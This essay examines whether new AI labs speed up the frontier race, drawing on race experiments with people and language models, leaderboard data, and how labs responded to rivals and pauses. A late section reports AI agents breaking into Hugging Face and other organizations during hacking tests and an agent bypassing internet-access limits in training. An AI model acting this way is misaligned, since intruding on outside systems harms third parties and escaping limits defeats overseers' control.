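Suppose the maximum is 90 percent and the race lasts nine rounds. Two players who always choose safe each earn 59 units, and two who always choose unsafe can each expect about 7. But a player who makes one unsafe move against a rival who makes none wins the race and can expect about 99. Each player is therefore tempted to take a little risk, although both can expect to earn less if they take a lot.

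After the first round, the 340 people who completed the experiment chose unsafe development in an average of 64 percent of their moves when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but players were equally careful at both. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict unsafe moves.

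The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high when the rival had just made one. A player who would otherwise make an unsafe move half the time would make one 65 to 70 percent of the time after a rival did, and would advance about 1.32 to 1.35 steps a round on average instead of 1.25. This loosely supports the view that a firm pushes harder when a rival does. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had failed. They also warn against reading it as cause and effect, because each move depends on everything both players did before.

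The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had made safe moves, the player who was behind was more likely to choose the unsafe move, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis included each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. In a simpler analysis that did not separate these cases, players who were ahead took more risks, if anything.

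Nobody played alone or against two rivals, so the experiment can't show how much faster people go because a competitor exists.

### Language models in larger groups

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game in pairs and had two OpenAI models play it in groups of three, four and five. They ran 30 races for each model and group size. The table gives the share of unsafe moves.

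| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models took more risks with four players than with three, and fewer with five than with four. If average steps per round measure speed, the fourth player's offset was −14 percent for GPT-5-nano and −3 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The fifth player's offset was 9 percent for GPT-5-nano and 4 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The effect of group size was therefore small.

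Even this small effect may not come from the number of rivals. Players share a fixed benefit each round, so each player earns less in a larger group. When everyone chooses safe, each earns 1 unit a round with two players, 0.33 with three and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. The instructions are also longer for larger groups. Pham and colleagues therefore do not attribute the differences to group size.

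In pairs, the models differed much more from one another than these groups did. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Only GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average.

People also varied more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, but every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. It predicted almost nothing about the moves of GPT-5-nano, which responded more to whether it was ahead or behind.

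The models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the player. Describing the company's executive as a risk-taker rather than as very cautious raised the share of unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. Larger models may do better, but copies of one model given the same instructions are still a poor stand-in for companies with different managers and investors.

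### From small races to AI companies

The stakes in these experiments were small. The Zurich students earned $45 to $50 on average for an hour and a half, and players in the AI race earned £2 plus a bonus of at most £5. Someone who would pay 50p for the pleasure of beating a rival treats a £2 prize as if it were worth £2.50, and in a lottery contest would spend a quarter more. The same pleasure would have little effect on spending when the prize is worth billions, unless a founder's wish to be first grows with the prize. Players also risked only money the researchers had given them, whereas a lab could lose its existing business after a setback.

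Short experimental races probably make laggards give up more easily than lagging AI labs would. In the Zurich experiment, tougher competition discouraged laggards less when the game was likely to last, and AI labs expect to compete for years. The students also chose quickly and alone, while a company can pay people to work out its best response. The response that maximized earnings was about twice as large as the students' response, so if labs calculate better than students, the Zurich results understate how strongly labs that are level with each other would react to tougher competition.

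Fernández Domingos and Han's game also lacks the shared danger in Gan's model. In their game, a setback ruins only the winner, so a player can ignore the risks its rival takes.

The researchers fixed the number of players before the start, so the experiments don't show how a company would react to an unexpected rival after signing contracts and hiring staff. An experiment could test this by letting players pay for research round by round and adding a rival halfway through. That would also test Lee and Wilde's prediction more fairly than a single investment at the start.

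Every player in these experiments could buy research at a fixed price, however much the others bought. The experiments therefore measure only how willing people are to compete. A new AI lab could also take chips and researchers from its rivals, which could slow them even if they were just as willing to compete.

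## What AI labs did when a rival appeared or paused

Since late 2022, rivals have surprised the leading AI labs several times, and reporters have often obtained the internal memos that followed. These cases involve real companies and real money, but there are few of them, and nobody can observe what the labs would have done without the rival. Company statements are partly public relations, so dates and budgets are better evidence than stated reasons.

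### How long a lead lasts and what it pays

How hard an entrant pushes incumbents depends partly on how well a lab can live with second place.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests of language models into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and according to Epoch AI no later model has led for even a third as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024 and a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

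Those figures count models, and a lab can overtake itself. Sorting Epoch's table by date gives these leaders from August 2025 to June 2026:

| Model | Lab | Release | Score | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
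| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | – |

Over almost eleven months, the leading model changed six times but the leading lab changed only twice, and OpenAI was first for all but 23 days. Arbel and Tokson write that the labs reshuffle their leaderboard positions monthly, which overstates the turnover on this index. However, the margins between the top models are small compared with the uncertainty in their scores. Epoch's range for Gemini 3 Pro is 150.9 to 160.4, and its range for GPT-5.2 Pro is 152.2 to 161.4.

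Followers are further behind than some headlines suggest. Fast Company Middle East reported that within a week of Claude Opus 4.6, the Chinese lab Z.ai had released an "Opus-like" model, GLM-5. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5 scores 146.5, about the same as a small OpenAI model from ten months earlier, while Opus 4.6 scores 155.6. The best open models are closer, trailing the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch.

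With the numbers in Gan's model, a 23-day lead over two tied rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33 to about 35 percent.

Revenue figures also suggest that second place is lucrative. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) reports annualized revenue, which is recent income scaled up to a full year. The Business Times put OpenAI above $40 billion that month, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. So OpenAI, which had led the index for most of the year, was apparently earning less than Anthropic. The order is uncertain, because Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) cites unnamed sources for a much higher figure. Either way, at least two labs are earning tens of billions of dollars a year at the same time.

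In today's market, a lab that loses a round keeps a large business, which weakens the pressure an entrant puts on incumbents. But the labs may be racing for a bigger prize, such as AI that can automate AI research. Current revenue is weak evidence of what the runner-up would keep if a rival built that first.

### Google after ChatGPT

A lab can respond to a rival by releasing finished work earlier, changing which products it works on, or spending more on research. In the race models, "effort" means only the last of these, including moving staff and chips into research. An earlier release gives customers and rivals earlier access to a capability the lab already has.

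| Rival's release | Incumbent's answer | Days between | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Google announces Bard, 6 February 2023 | 68 | LaMDA, an internal chatbot |
| DeepSeek's R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | 11 | o3-mini, previewed in December 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 23 | GPT-5.2, in development for months |

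Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times in December 2022 that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red". Google reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to build AI prototypes and products until its conference in May. In February 2023 it announced a test version of the chatbot Bard, which Fortune (2023) describes as running on LaMDA.

Google could probably have released a chatbot earlier. Grant and Metz attribute its reluctance to chatbots being a poor fit for digital advertising, which brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue. This is Arrow's replacement effect. Once ChatGPT existed, Google's search business was at risk whether or not Google released its own chatbot, so waiting no longer protected that business.

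Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has given a rough estimate of ChatGPT's effect on Google. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". His estimate covers only the timing of a product launch.

Part of that time came from looser checks. A January 2023 New York Times article, reprinted by the Khaleej Times, describes a Google presentation on a review process called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products faster. Google also planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. In Armstrong's model, teams also accept more risk when a rival gets close. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, add that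 workers complained of compromises on misinformation.

There is less evidence of a bigger research budget. Google planned more than 20 new products for 2023, but its parent company, Alphabet, cut about 12,000 jobs that January. The change most likely to have affected research came in April, when Google merged its two main AI research groups, Brain and DeepMind. Pichai said the merger would "significantly accelerate" progress, as did Google DeepMind (2023). If he was right, the new rival sped up Google's research by prompting it to end duplicated work inside the company. The race models leave out this effect because they treat each firm as a single team.

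### US labs after DeepSeek's R1

On 27 January 2025, when worry about DeepSeek's cheap R1 model set off a sell-off in AI stocks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive. He added, according to The Hill, "it’s legit invigorating to have a new competitor! we will pull up some releases."

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites a Wired report that the company had moved the release forward because of DeepSeek's R1. If so, it can't have moved it far, because OpenAI (2025) had previewed the model in December, and on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman posted that it would launch in about two weeks.

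The terms of o3-mini's release may have changed more than its date. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) notes that it was OpenAI's first reasoning model for free users. According to BGR, Altman promised free access on 23 January, three days after DeepSeek released R1 and before the stock market reacted.

R1 also put pressure on OpenAI's closed-model policy. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that Altman admitted the company needed a new open-source strategy. By April OpenAI was planning an open model, and in August it released gpt-oss-120b. Rao, a commentator, told Fortune (2025) that he didn't see the plan as mainly a reaction to DeepSeek, but he thought OpenAI would lose influence if it ignored open-source developers.

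Meta hardly changed its budget after the DeepSeek sell-off. Two days later, it reaffirmed a plan to spend $60 to $65 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, up from $39 billion in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had announced the plan the week before. According to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Weighs In on DeepSeek and AI Spending*, that was two days after OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle unveiled a $500 billion data centre project. If Meta was reacting to anyone, it was more likely reacting to that project than to R1.

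An efficient newcomer like DeepSeek could have pushed other labs' budgets in either direction. If strong models need fewer chips than expected, a lab can spend less for the same result, or spend more because each dollar buys more. Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business* reports that Zuckerberg said it was too early to tell. He kept Meta's spending plan.

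### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Epoch's index from OpenAI in November 2025. On 1 December, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a "code red". He asked for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to put off other projects, including autonomous AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personalized, according to the summary of the memo in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025).

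OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo, but had started work on it earlier. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told reporters that the company had been building the model for many months. She said the code red had helped with the release but did not explain its timing. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, points out that customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the code red.

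OpenAI changed where its people and computing power went, and Simo said more of both were going to ChatGPT. The money came from plans that OpenAI had put off. Fortune (2025) reports that these included revenue projects the company was counting on to break even by 2030, so OpenAI gave up some future income to fund its reaction.

A reaction like this can slow the research that matters most for a given milestone. If the milestone is an AI system that can work alone for weeks, a lab that moves staff from autonomous agents to a faster chatbot slows its progress toward that milestone, even though its staff feel more hurried. OpenAI's later work on agents shows that any delay was short.

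OpenAI then released models more often. GPT-5.1 had come 98 days after GPT-5, while the next four numbered versions followed at an average interval of 40 days. OpenAI's standard models gained about 11 points a year on Epoch's index from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, and about 13 points a year from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. The uncertainty in each score is much larger than that difference, so the shorter intervals don't prove that research sped up.

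Meta is the clearest case of a laggard that kept competing. Goldman (2026) reports that after falling behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, Meta forecast capital spending of up to $135 billion for 2026, about twice its plan for the year before. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6, about three points below the leader. The step-by-step model predicts that laggards do less research when competition increases, but Meta could fund its research from advertising and learn from methods that had already leaked.

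Meta's extra spending may not be a reaction to its rivals. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reports that the four companies together planned to spend 77 percent more in 2026 than in 2025. They may all be responding to the same good news, as in Cockburn and Henderson's study of drug research.

### Labs that led to more labs

OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly in response to Google, which had bought the London lab DeepMind the year before. That May, Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email that later came out in court, that AI was probably going to happen anyway and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board, started xAI in 2023. Goldman adds that by late 2025 dozens of top OpenAI researchers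 had gone to Meta's new AI group or to Thinking Machines, a lab founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

Models with a fixed number of firms leave out the chance that one new lab inspires another. Suppose that, in the example based on Loury's model, founding the fourth lab creates an even chance that a fifth will follow. The field's expected speed is then about 4.1 instead of 3.84, and the fourth lab's offset, counting the fifth lab among its rivals, drops from 27 percent to about minus 8. A somewhat smaller chance would still be enough to cancel everything the incumbents cut.

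The order of events doesn't prove that one lab caused the next. Some of the same people might have started companies anyway as investors' interest in AI grew, and a new lab staffed by another's researchers leaves its parent with fewer of them. But the sequence is evidence against complete replacement, which would require a competitor to have closed or stayed out because of the newcomer. The closest well-known case is Inflection, a start-up whose founders and most other staff moved to Microsoft in 2024 and continued their work there with far more chips.

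### What rivals did when OpenAI paused

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives these dates.

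A second pause followed in September, after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India quotes OpenAI's promise to stop all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

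Other labs kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses. The rivals' releases are weak evidence of how they reacted, because they must have done most of the work before OpenAI paused. A rival that sped up in August would have moved chips and people into research, which outsiders can't see.

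Some rivals held back too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. But Anthropic's own models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, so it had its own reasons to be careful. Even if labs aren't reacting to each other, a shared scare can slow them all down, just as good news about the field can speed them all up.

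Pauses this short would also barely delay a breakthrough. If one of four equal labs stops completely for two weeks and the others do not react, the average wait grows by three and a half days, a quarter of the pause. OpenAI's first pause covered only part of its training, so it should have caused a smaller delay.

Labs' stated intentions mostly depend on what others do. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the labs, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to only the first. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow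 down.

These promises commit the labs to little, since neither evaluators nor endorsements stop any training. They could still help, because evaluators inside several labs would make a pause easier to verify. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can stop a race only if each sees quickly when the other stops. Until then, the labs acknowledge limits to restraining themselves alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) describes a revised policy under which Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

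Anthropic's condition makes sense in Gan's model, where a small slowdown by one of four labs makes the others speed up if the prize is moderate. The condition also makes the leading lab the one most able to pause, and the leading labs are often within a point or two of each other on Epoch's index.

### Money that labs can move and money they can't

AI labs pay for research partly in advance, like the firms in Loury's model, and partly as they go, like those in Lee and Wilde's. A data centre takes years to plan and build, and Meta kept to its plan in the week that R1 upset the markets. But OpenAI moved staff and computing power between projects within days of declaring a code red.

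Companies seldom cancel a half-built data centre, but they do raise their spending plans, even within a year. Amazon raised its 2026 plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, July 2026), and Alphabet raised its own to between $195 and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet’s stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, July 2026). A new rival could therefore lead companies to buy more chips, but the chips would arrive many months later.

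A chip that a lab has already paid for can still act as a running cost, because a lab that uses it for research gives up the income it could earn by serving customers, every month until the research succeeds. OpenAI complained in 2024 that it could hardly find enough computing power to meet demand, as Fortune recalled a year later. While customers are waiting for capacity, Lee and Wilde's assumption of running costs fits AI better than the long contracts suggest.

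The share of computing power that goes to research then matters more than the total. If a lab splits its chips evenly between research and customers, and a new rival leads it to move a tenth of all its chips from customers to research, research gets 20 percent more computing power without new spending. Under the square-root rule, the lab's research goes about 10 percent faster. Labs seldom publish this split, so a lab could speed up or slow down its research in response to a rival without a visible change in its budget.

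### The overall trend in capability

If adding a lab speeds up the field by much, progress should quicken after the lab arrives. Epoch AI found one clear change of pace, in April 2024, when the best score on its index went from rising about 8 points a year to rising about 15.

The timing fits the view that closely matched rivals push each other harder. GPT-4 had led alone for about a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024, and the pace of progress nearly doubled around then. xAI had also released its first model a few months earlier. But Epoch links the change to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Rivalry may have sped up the development of those methods, or labs may have been ready for them anyway.

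Growth in computing power makes it even harder to isolate one lab's effect. AI chip capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, which under the square-root rule multiplies research speed by about 1.8 a year. At that rate, chip growth alone would match the fourth lab's 22 percent gain in Loury's example within four months. To separate the two effects, an analyst would have to know to within four months when the entrant began to affect research speed, which is difficult when a lab spends a year or more building its first model.

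Founders and investors start labs when they expect rapid progress and large rewards, so faster progress after a burst of new labs may only mean that they predicted it correctly, not that the new labs caused it.

Later arrivals have had no visible effect on the pace of progress. Thinking Machines and Meta's new group both started in 2025, and several Chinese labs moved closer to the frontier over the following year. The best score on Epoch's index kept rising at about the same pace, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Either complete replacement or a speed-up too small for the index to detect could explain this. If a new lab raised the pace from 15 points a year to 18, the best score would be only 3 points higher after a year, and Epoch's range for a single model such as GPT-5 is 9 points wide.
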